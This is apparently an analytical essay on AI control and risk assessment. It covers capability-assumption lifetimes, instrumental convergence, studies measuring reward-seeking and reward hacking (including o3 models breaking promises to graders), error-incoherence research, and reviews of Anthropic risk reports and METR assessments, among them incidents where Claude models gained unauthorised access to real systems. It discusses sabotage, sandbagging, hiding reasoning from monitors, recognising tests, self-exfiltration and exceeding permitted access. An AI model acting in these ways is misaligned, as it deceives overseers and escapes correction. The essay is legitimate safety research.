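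Uneven capabilities are useful to control research because the abilities people want from a system partly differ from those it needs to cause harm. An agent that can do weeks of engineering but is poor at stealth can do much of the work W while staying within the limits. However, companies cannot treat weakness at one kind of judgement as evidence of weakness at another. Epoch's tasks did not test whether the models could deceive anyone, and a model that cannot pick out the key finding in a dataset may still be able to hide a flaw in a program.

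### How long a capability assumption stays valid

Suppose that an agent would become able to hide a harmful project once it could manage tasks eight times as long as it can now. If that length doubles every *T* months, the assumption lasts for

*T* × log₂ 8 = 3*T*

months. With *T* = 6, that is a year and a half. If progress becomes twice as fast, it is nine months, and a company that needs three months for testing and outside review has only six months of use left.

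METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, estimates that such a doubling of speed has happened. Using internal data, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Readers cannot check most of the strongest evidence, because Anthropic redacted it. By contrast, Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon finds no significant overall acceleration of AI research at the company, so the assumption may stop being true sooner at one company than at another.

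Models already do best at well-specified tasks. Neither finding shows how fast stealth or strategic judgement is improving, and an argument from inability depends on that rate. Those abilities might lag for years, or they might catch up quickly if developers start training agents for longer and less well-defined work, which customers are likely to want.

METR implied that its finding would soon be out of date, since it expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust "in the coming months". It examined models from February and March and published the results on 19 May, when the evidence was already two months old. Companies can deal with this by limiting a claim to particular models. For instance, the Anthropic argument that METR (2026) reviewed in May covers the automation of research by Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model, so a more capable model needs a new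 argument. Limiting a claim to particular models is better than setting an end date, as long as someone checks which abilities have changed before the company uses a new model internally.

Renewing the claim for every new model also means taking the risk again each time. Engels and colleagues express this as a half-life. If each attempt to bring a new system under oversight fails with probability *p*, if a failure is permanent and if the attempts come at intervals of τ, then the time until the chance of having kept control falls to one half is

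*t*½ = τ × ln(½) / ln(1 − *p*)

If a company builds a new system every six months and each has a 10% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure reaches 50% after about 3.3 years. With a 1% chance per system, this takes about 34 years. The company can lengthen this period by lowering the risk for each system or by building new ones less often.

### Does control of early systems protect anyone from their successors?

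Wentworth objects that even complete success in controlling early, limited systems would leave most of the danger in place. In his account, a company uses its first very capable AI to work out how to align a superintelligence. Without plotting anything, the AI produces what Wentworth calls slop, research that looks right at first glance but is wrong. Nobody notices the errors because solutions to this problem are hard to verify. The company then builds a superintelligence that it cannot control, even though every control claim about the early system may have been true.

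The unevenness of AI's abilities gives this story some support. A commenter on Wentworth's post argued that an AI able to solve old puzzles in physics or biology would surely be useful for alignment too. A defender of the objection replied that an AI may succeed in fields where people can check its answers and still fail where they cannot. Training rewards whatever persuades the evaluators, so when they cannot check the answers, it may favour flattering or plausible ones over correct ones. Epoch's results fit this account, though they concern the quality of research in general rather than alignment work.

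Buck Shlegeris, who helped found the field of AI control, agreed that the post was a reasonable statement of the field's limitations, but not that it was a reason to give control less than, say, 20% of all safety research. He considered it robustly good to prevent early scheming systems from escaping or massively sabotaging research. Eight months later, Wentworth replied that they had found their point of disagreement but had not debated it. Wentworth expects scheming by early systems to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

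Another reply illustrated the dispute with an example in which early systems bring a 10% risk of catastrophe and superintelligence a 99% risk. The chance of surviving both is then 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9%. If an extra billion dollars for control halves the first risk, the chance rises to 0.95%. If the same sum for alignment cuts the second risk from 99% to 98%, it rises to 1.8%. The reply concluded that both are worth the money. But the alignment spending improves the chance of survival by 18 times as much, which is close to Wentworth's point. This ranking depends on the assumed numbers. If the two risks and their reductions were swapped, control would gain 18 times as much as alignment.

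Advocates of control now want to do more than prevent disasters. They also want to get useful research, including alignment research, out of systems that may be working against them. This makes W much more demanding in a control claim, because people must be able to trust the research as well as avoid disaster. One hope is to use AI systems that are trustworthy and capable enough to take over safety research from people without being superintelligent. Critics answer that companies would use the same methods to build superintelligence faster, so the time available for alignment would not grow. A defender of control conceded that this may be right, but pointed out that the same objection applies to anything that gives developers more options.

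Another worry is that by preventing small disasters in the short term, control may also prevent the alarm that would make governments and companies slow down. But control could also increase alarm if overseers caught an AI system trying to escape and the company published the evidence, which would be unusually persuasive.

Both sides agree that the capability assumption holds only temporarily. In an earlier essay, *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, advocates wrote that control methods depend on "a sufficiently small gap in capabilities" between the strongest systems and the people and weaker AIs that check them. They expected that these methods could not ensure safety with "wildly superintelligent" systems, and advised companies to be very wary of building any.

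## The assumption that the system pursues goals of its own

Because nobody can measure a system's motives well, control researchers assume that it will attempt harm. This assumption doesn't specify what the attempts would look like, so many control proposals also assume an agent that has one stable goal, plans far ahead and picks whatever action it expects to serve that goal best. Such an agent has reason to protect its goal and its freedom to act, since it would achieve less if people changed or stopped it. Bostrom's superintelligence is an agent of this kind, as are the agents in most of the formal results on shutdown.

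Companies train models to give answers that people rate well and to finish tasks that a program can check. They do not set out to build an agent with goals of its own, but training may still produce something like one. Whether it does affects which tests can support a control claim.

### Why almost any goal might lead to resistance

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that very different goals would give AI systems the same basic drives, such as self-preservation. Bostrom later called this instrumental convergence. The argument needs four premises:

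1. The system has a goal that concerns the world beyond its next output.
2. It chooses actions by their expected effect on that goal, and it can foresee that people may stop or change it.
3. Staying on, keeping its goal and gaining resources would help with almost any such goal.
4. It has some way of securing these things that costs it less than they are worth.

If all four hold, the system will try to avoid shutdown even if its goal is harmless. Gunter and colleagues point out that it might do so by behaving well until it can copy itself out of its designers' reach.

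Turner and colleagues stated the third premise mathematically in 2019. In a much simplified version, an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and reach any of nine others. If the ten outcomes have random values, each is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is best for nine goals out of ten. With *n* outcomes open to a running agent, the share is *n*/(*n* + 1).

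But developers do not pick goals at random. If training rewards a system for stopping on request, the number of other outcomes matters much less. Some goals even favour shutdown. Gunter and colleagues mention an agent that loses something at every step until it is off, so it shuts down as soon as it can. That agent is fairly safe but useless. Many ordinary tasks fall in between. For example, an agent that must book a flight by Friday gains little from running until Sunday and nothing from a second data centre.

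The first two premises are also open to doubt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, point out that systems which optimise a fixed goal are a tiny fraction of all possible systems. They conclude that AI systems will not act as optimisers unless developers put considerable effort into making them do so. I think this argument has the same weakness as the one about nine goals out of ten. Engineers build chess programs because they win, even though such programs are a tiny fraction of all possible programs.

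Looking for a single goal may be a mistake. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suggests describing models in terms of patterns, which are computations that particular contexts trigger and that influence what the model does. A model might have one pattern that repairs failing tests, another that apologises to annoyed customers, and nothing that governs both. Instrumental convergence would then apply only to patterns that look ahead, and only in the contexts that trigger them.

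### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Casper and Mindermann distinguish three properties that people often conflate when they imagine advanced AI: autonomy, generality and intelligence. Their examples are AlphaFold (which predicts the shapes of proteins), a robotic lawn mower and a future self-driving car. The table compares these with two common products and lists a suggested form of control for each.

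| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Low | Low | High | Checking its predictions in a laboratory |
| Robotic lawn mower | High | Low | Low | An off switch and a fence |
| Future self-driving car | High | Low | High | Exact definitions of failure, with automatic safeguards |
| Chat assistant | Low | High | High | Steering, and filters on its answers |
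| Coding agent | Rising | High | High | Stopping and correcting it, and safeguards that hold against an adversary |

The imagined agent is high on all three properties, and coding agents come closest to it. But a system can have all three without having a goal of its own. It could work alone for days, in any field and at an expert's level, and still drop one task for the next whenever its instructions changed. The lawn mower, by contrast, keeps the same goal of short grass all summer, but it is easy to control because it has no representation of its off switch.

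### Tools, services and what customers bought

Some researchers hoped companies could avoid building agents. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI", which would work like a map program that shows possible routes and leaves the driving to a person. In 2019 the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed meeting the demand for AI with many services, each with a limited task, instead of one general agent. Critics replied that agents would outcompete these systems because having a person approve and carry out every step slows the work.

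The market has developed as the critics expected. Casper and Mindermann report that companies released agents at a sharply rising rate in 2025 and gave them more autonomy. They also report that in early 2026 the open-source agent OpenClaw and its derivatives became the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. Doubts about reliability and security are holding some customers back, but they are still experimenting with agents.

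Drexler was partly right, though. A company usually starts an agent for one task and ends it when the task is done, so many agents work much like bounded services. He also warned against assuming that a system trained with rewards must want rewards, because developers use reward as a signal to direct training. Researchers have since begun to test what training with rewards produces.

### What raters and graders reward

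Developers train chat assistants partly on people's ratings, which can teach a model to please people instead of helping them, as GPT-4o's flattery showed. For agents, they rely heavily on reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and an automated process adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a set of software tests or another model. Its scores only approximate what the developers want, and a model reward hacks when it exploits the difference.

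In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained models to find hidden bad behaviour in other models. They tried one reward for how concerning the results looked and another for finding a behaviour they had planted. Both rewards failed because the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they had not established. Results improved when a judge compared two investigations of the same model, and when half of the training cases contained nothing to find. Trained this way, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the stronger Opus 4.6, and hardly ever raised a false alarm.

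None of this requires a long-term goal. The auditors did more of whatever had scored well, and a better grader removed much of the problem. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes a similar pattern in four games with built-in loopholes, which models often learned to exploit without being told to.

Reward-seeking is a broader tendency than reward hacking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A model that has merely learned to skip difficult tests is a reward hacker, but it may not represent a grader. A reward-seeker would stop skipping the tests if it learned that the grader no longer rewarded this.

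### Measuring whether a model sides with its grader

A reward-seeker and a model that wants what its developers want behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To separate them, Højmark and colleagues created a conflict. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader preferred one thing and the developer or users preferred the opposite, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents included fake news articles, memos and papers, about 4,600 for each side of the conflict, and described what each party wanted without describing how any AI behaved. If *f* is a feature of the model's work, the measure is

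gap = logit(rate of *f* when the grader wants *f*) − logit(rate of *f* when the grader wants the opposite)

where logit(*r*) = ln(*r*/(1 − *r*)). A positive gap means that the model sides with its grader.

The prompt could have included the grader's preference, but a capable model may interpret this as a test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in one case and wrote the code that users wanted.

The method was checked on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please the grader, one the users and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks the method identified the right target every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, possibly because the original model already did.

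They then applied the method to four stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3, which was aimed at capability and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided with the grader on trivial matters, such as which quotation marks to use, more at the end of the run than at the beginning. The balance between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more responsive to authority. The increase was clear on some tasks but doubtful on others.

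The most striking result comes from a test of honesty in which the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Stage of training | Broken promises if the grader wants the task done | Broken promises if the grader wants honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

By these rates, believing that the grader wanted the task done roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early stage and multiplied them by about 68 at the late stage. In the 87% case, the model had also learned from the documents that OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, but it still broke its promise about as often as before it had learned anything from them. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports.

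Training that explicitly taught gpt-oss-120b to hack rewards raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. The same kind of training raised the shift in Kimi K2.5 only from 2 to 15 points. In December, vigji (2026) reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that an attempt to reproduce the o3 result had failed on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The o3 and Olmo results may well both be correct, since the models and their training differ, but it isn't safe to assume that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seekers.

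The o3 results also don't describe the product that OpenAI released, which had safety training. But newer models show signs of the tendency. Højmark and colleagues cite METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested in the same way. They also cite Anthropic's finding that about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8 contained internal signs of attention to a grader, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one.

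### Why training might favour grader-pleasers

Training can spread a habit that nobody meant to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks such habits with the Price equation, which George Price introduced in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the frequency of genes. In its simplest form,

change in the average of *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*

where *z* is the trait, *w* is how strongly training reinforces an attempt and *w̄* is the average of *w*. Suppose an agent skips asking for permission in 20% of its attempts, and those attempts succeed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. If training reinforces attempts in proportion to their success, the share without permission rises to 23% after one round and passes half after eight. The grader scored only success.

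This weakens evidence from tests on an unfinished model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning does help to predict its later behaviour, but that some behaviours become far more or far less common along the way. Its formula for the weight a behaviour gains in each round is

Δθ = κη · π · *Ā*

where π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, *Ā* is their average advantage in score, and κη is a constant of the training method. Because π appears in the formula, a well-rewarded behaviour can stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly.

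Variety in training may favour reward-seeking in particular. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a mathematical framework for the pressures that make traits more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. For example, if a developer runs a million training attempts in a single environment, a trick that works only there can be practised in all of them. If the developer spreads those attempts evenly over 1,000 environments, each such trick can be practised in only 1,000 attempts, while the strategy "work out what the grader wants and do it" can still gain from all million.

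Varied training also favors general strategies other than reward-seeking. One reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic also carries over between environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Doing what the developers intend carries over too, and it scores as well as reward-seeking wherever the grader is right. Reward-seeking scores higher only where the grader is wrong, so fixing bad graders should reduce its advantage even if training stays varied.

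Even perfect graders would not determine which motive a model learns. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that training determines a model's motives less tightly than its actions. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several related motives that could lead a model to score well in training, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise. One reason for doubt is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that a shortcut is allowed, so that taking it does not teach the model to disobey.

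### How far alignment training carries over

Developers also train models to behave well, and a control claim could rely on that training if it carried over to every situation. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that some of it carries over surprisingly far. They trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did stories about AI systems that behave well.

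Training on cases that resembled the test also raised the score on that test, but did not improve results in separate audits. A company with only the test score could not have told this model apart from one that had really changed. In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

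Reward-seeking would explain some of this. Højmark and colleagues suggest that when developers train a reward-seeking model to stop misbehaving, it may learn only what the grader wants in that setting and keep its underlying preferences. But a model that has no concept of the grader can also improve only in the training setting, because it has learned narrow habits. Test scores alone do not distinguish these explanations.

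### Whether errors look like a goal or like noise

A system with a wrong goal should fail in a consistent direction, while an erratic one should fail differently each time. Hägele and colleagues turned this into a measurement. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. If the right order is 100 boxes, an agent that always orders 110 has a squared error of 100, all of it from bias. An agent that orders 90 half the time and 110 the other half also has an average squared error of 100, but all of it comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second.

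They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This held even for repeated attempts at the same question, where longer and shorter attempts were about equally accurate. Larger models made fewer errors overall. Their errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions and tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

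In another experiment, closer to the imagined agent, Hägele and colleagues trained small models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. I would put less weight on their incoherence measure than they do, because it can make deliberate failure look like noise. If success scores 1 and failure scores 0, a model that fails a task with probability *q* has an average squared error of *q*, of which *q*² is bias and *q*(1 − *q*) is variance. Incoherence is the variance's share of the error, or 1 − *q*. A model that deliberately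 fails one attempt in 20 would therefore score as 95% incoherent, so a high score is not evidence against occasional sabotage. This arithmetic does not explain why incoherence rose with longer reasoning, since that rise appeared at similar accuracy.

The tasks also had clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts, the model's deviation from its training objective and the objective's deviation from what the developers intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tests, but worry that it would dominate in capable models with badly specified rewards. Reward hacking exploits this second part. The o3 experiments concern situations in which the grader rewards something other than what the developer wants, so a model could behave erratically in one study and consistently do what the grader rewards in the other.

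This seems to be roughly how current models behave. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes models that write expected answers into their code or play down problems to score well. It says this misalignment is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles a motive to do well in training and tests. The models Hägele and colleagues tested are also much weaker than those of late 2026, and their results on model size give no firm basis for predicting how coherent the newer models are.

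### Different tests for different systems

The evidence leaves three possibilities that a control claim may have to cover: a coherent adversary, a grader-pleaser and an erratic worker.

| System | Typical failure | Useful test | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent adversary | Rare, well-chosen harm when overseers are unlikely to notice | People or models play the adversary against the safeguards | Whether the real system is better at it than they were |
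| Grader-pleaser | Work that satisfies the check and is wrong | Changing what the model believes the grader wants | What it does where nobody can check |
| Erratic worker | Different mistakes on repeated attempts | Many trials on representative tasks | Rare situations that the trials left out |

The coding agent from the earlier examples shows why it matters which system the company has. One engineer has time to read only about a quarter of its changes carefully. Suppose a grader-pleaser gains 1 point by cheating unnoticed and loses 9 if someone catches it. If it expects to be caught with probability *c*, cheating pays only when

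(1 − *c*) × 1 > *c* × 9

that is, when *c* is below 10%. Reading a random quarter of the changes would deter it, as long as the engineer recognises most of the cheating and the agent expects the checks. The o3 results suggest that such expectations can have a large effect, since promise-breaking was at 9% when the late model believed that the grader wanted honesty. An adversary that valued success at 1,000 points would go ahead unless its chance of being caught was above 99%. For the erratic worker the checks catch some mistakes but deter none.

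Repeating a task helps more with an erratic agent than with one that consistently pursues a goal. If an erratic agent gets a task wrong one time in ten and its mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three attempts is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Hägele and colleagues found the same effect in o4-mini, whose variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers they averaged, while its bias did not change. A vote among three agents that aim to please the grader would mostly confirm whatever pleases the grader. Voting is also little help with actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email.

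Safeguards that hold against an adversary may not be enough for other kinds of agent. The earlier figure of a 10% yearly risk from an adversary depends on the company withdrawing the agent after catching one attempt. A company is unlikely to withdraw an agent over an honest mistake, so an erratic agent would stay in use. If it makes a harmful mistake in one of every 1,000 changes, or 50 a year, a reviewer who misses 1 in 100 of them has about a 39% chance of letting at least one through each year.

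The same model may also seek reward on some tasks but not others. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, and expect that a model might reason about graders while coding and rely on simpler habits in conversation. A company that has tested its model for reward-seeking on programming tasks therefore knows little about whether the same model seeks reward as a customer-service agent. Bronson Schoen, a co-author of the paper, notes that the models they studied had almost certainly never trained alongside other agents, whereas newer ones presumably have. Schoen adds that some of the newer agents' behaviour in groups does not look like that of a single agent seeking its own reward.

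## How published claims of low risk are argued and reviewed

A company seldom knows whether its model is a coherent adversary, tries to please its graders or behaves erratically, so a claim that the model is safe to use should ideally hold in all three cases. In October 2025 Anthropic published what was, as far as it knew, the first full attempt by a leading developer to argue such a claim for its own models. METR has since reviewed several of Anthropic's reports and agreed each time that the risk was low, though often for reasons other than Anthropic's.

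### The pilot report of 2025

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that Claude Opus 4 posed a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The quoted phrase serves as p in the general form of a control claim, instead of a number. They called the document a risk report, not a safety case, because it estimates the existing risk without arguing that the risk is below a level set in advance.

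The report covers nine pathways to the failure X. A model might, for example, undermine safety research, hide flaws in code to help a later misaligned model, copy itself out of the company's computers or distort decisions in a major government. Three general claims weigh against all nine:

- Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work.
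- On complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when prompted to.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one interaction to the next.

The claims about long tasks and hiding set the ceiling C, while the claim about goals is about propensity. Anthropic supported all of these claims with capability tests, an audit of the model's alignment, the behaviour of models already in use, and trials in which auditors looked for flaws researchers had deliberately trained into a model.

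In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with the report's conclusion and with its assessment of every pathway. METR fully accepted the claim about long tasks and "mostly" agreed with the other two claims.

Anthropic and METR disagreed mainly about whether a model would need to reason in order to hide a bad aim. Anthropic argued that a deceptive model would have had to work out its deception without any written reasoning, which seemed very unlikely. METR replied that a model might not need to work anything out, because training could make it a habit to leave a bad aim unmentioned, much as a person can avoid an awkward subject without deciding to each time.

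METR's worry came from an exchange with Anthropic, which had first told it that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A reviewer who saw only the finished text would have had no reason to ask for those details.

The same doubt applied to the alignment audit, since a model might also recognise a test without writing anything about it. The trials with planted flaws gave little reassurance because the flaws were broad, common and easy to trigger, and METR wanted to know whether auditors would catch rare or subtle ones. Anthropic had also argued that a misaligned model would have little reason to appear weaker than it was, because people would then use it less and give it fewer opportunities. METR rejected this argument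 because a model might prefer to wait for better opportunities.

METR doubted the evidence about Opus 4's motives but still considered significant sabotage unlikely, citing experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited capabilities.

The review took about two months. METR saw an unredacted report, sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, and asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but interviewed only one. An earlier version of the review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. After Anthropic's revisions, the final version listed three significant and nine minor issues.

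### An inability that did not last

The limit of tens of minutes was soon out of date. METR studied four companies and found that, by early 2026, agents were completing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, although it found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis. It mainly disagreed about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, because the model might have recognised tests and the assessment had missed some mild misbehaviour. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. This kind of evidence is not available before a model's release, or at all if the company never releases it.

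In June, METR (2026) tried to establish quickly what Anthropic's Mythos 5 could not do by testing it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The tasks were not hard enough to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement on the model's poor choices in an open-ended research task, the trend from earlier models and information from Anthropic. The judgement may well have been right, but it is much weaker support for a ceiling C than a test that the model clearly fails.

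### How the August 2026 estimate fits together

The misalignment section of Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in mid-August, covers models up to 15 July, mainly Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable system that Anthropic used only internally. The section's main claims no longer include a limit on the length of tasks.

Failure X now means that a model with powerful access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of serious later harm. Anthropic kept eight of the nine pathways from 2025 and dropped the one about leaks that damage the developer. The definition excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code, so the claim does not cover an erratic agent, however harmful its errors. In a commentary also called *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the definition also gives too little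 attention to incidental harm, which an agent causes while pursuing another aim.

Anthropic defines risk as the expected catastrophic harm that remains after safeguards have done their work, and divides it into parts:

total risk = known misalignment + unknown pervasive misalignment + unknown context-dependent misalignment + deliberately engineered misalignment + pathways not on the list

Misalignment is known if there is reason to think it exists. It is pervasive if it appears across a wide range of inputs, so that training or testing ought to reveal it, and context-dependent if it appears only in circumstances narrow enough for tests to miss. For each of these kinds,

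risk = P(it occurs) × harm if it occurs × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The table gives Anthropic's ratings. "Severe" means that the misalignment could contribute to one of the eight pathways.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has observed it | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
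| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low, for chance and harm together | (see left) | Low |

Anthropic argues that the harm from known misalignment is low because the models misbehave while trying to do well at their given task. It offers four reasons to think pervasive misalignment is unlikely: earlier models with similar training showed none, models that researchers deliberately made misaligned were easy to recognise, the new models' training was somewhat unlikely to have produced it unnoticed, and the alignment assessment did not find it. The arguments about context-dependent misalignment are similar but weaker, though Anthropic adds that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe and is not yet capable enough to do so.

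Mowshowitz correctly calls the formula an accounting identity, since it would hold whatever the numbers were. The formula still helps critics identify the term they dispute. Mowshowitz disputes the distinction between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment, because the context might be any situation the model confidently classifies as not a test. Such a model could behave badly in most real use and still count as context-dependent.

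### The claim that supports most of the others

Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, is not in the formula, but most of the ratings depend on it. A covert capability is an ability to intentionally undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to evaluate models and limit harm. The evidence is that the models do poorly when tested on reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing when to misbehave. If the models cannot hide misalignment, failing to find any is good evidence that they are not misaligned.

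A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. Suppose that before any checks, there is a 10% chance that a model has severe, pervasive misalignment. Four independent checks would miss it with probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/5 and 1/5 if the model cannot hide it, so all four miss it 1 time in 100. A misaligned model with strong covert capabilities passes all four, as does an aligned model. If *c* is the chance that a misaligned model has such capabilities, the chance that a model with four clean results is misaligned is

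0.1*m* / (0.1*m* + 0.9), where *m* = 0.01(1 − *c*) + *c*

| Chance of strong covert capabilities, *c* | Chance of misalignment after four clean results |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 10% |

A 10% chance that the model has covert capabilities therefore makes the remaining risk about eleven times as large. Adding more checks of the same kind would barely help, because a model that could fool four of them could also fool ten.

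The argument about safeguards also depends partly on this claim. For harm that people could still reverse, Anthropic reasons that a model would probably have to try more than once, that some attempts would happen where the company was watching, that the company would notice at least one, and that it would then act in time. If each of these four steps has a 90% chance of holding given the ones before it, all four hold about 66% of the time. This fits the cautious wording "likely to be mitigated", but a model better at hiding would make several of the steps less likely to hold.

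The argument therefore depends mostly on limited capability. The alignment evidence is useful mainly if the models cannot hide, and the safeguards are a backup in case both fail. Anthropic's list of limitations begins with the possibility that covert capabilities are stronger than it believes. It also includes the possibilities that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale and that models might recognise more tests than Anthropic thinks. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also accepts in the report that many of its other claims would fail if the claim of limited capability did.

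The report includes some evidence against its own conclusion. Mowshowitz points to passages on how much training had exposed the models' written reasoning to pressure from graders, the same problem that METR had revealed through its questions in 2025. The report also includes a review in which Claude raised the concern that training may have taught the models to do well in the alignment assessment.

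Anthropic rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose the higher rating because recent security incidents had made it less certain. However, it also rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and the overall risk includes that risk, so the overall rating could not have been "very low".

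### What the summer's incidents did to the argument

On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found the three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a fourth incident, from January, which staff found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

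The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate case on 4 August. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a security exercise, and in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic had not reviewed those transcripts when it published the Risk Report. It published its analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), ten weeks later.

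In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, namely motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. This explanation is consistent with the report, which describes known misalignment in models that try too hard to finish a task. Anthropic had at one point played down the alignment problems. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays Nathan Calvin's criticism that the company told Congress the incidents were best understood as a result of the configuration error, and later retreated from that claim. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

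The incidents do more to weaken the inference from an absence of findings. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real system in January, and Anthropic did not know until August, even though nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the model was hiding. A company can evidently miss serious misbehaviour for months even if the model has no ability to act covertly. The much larger search restores some support for the inference because it covered far more than security tests, but it took place after the report had already relied on the absence of such findings.

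### What METR concluded in October, and what it could see

On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment of the August argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

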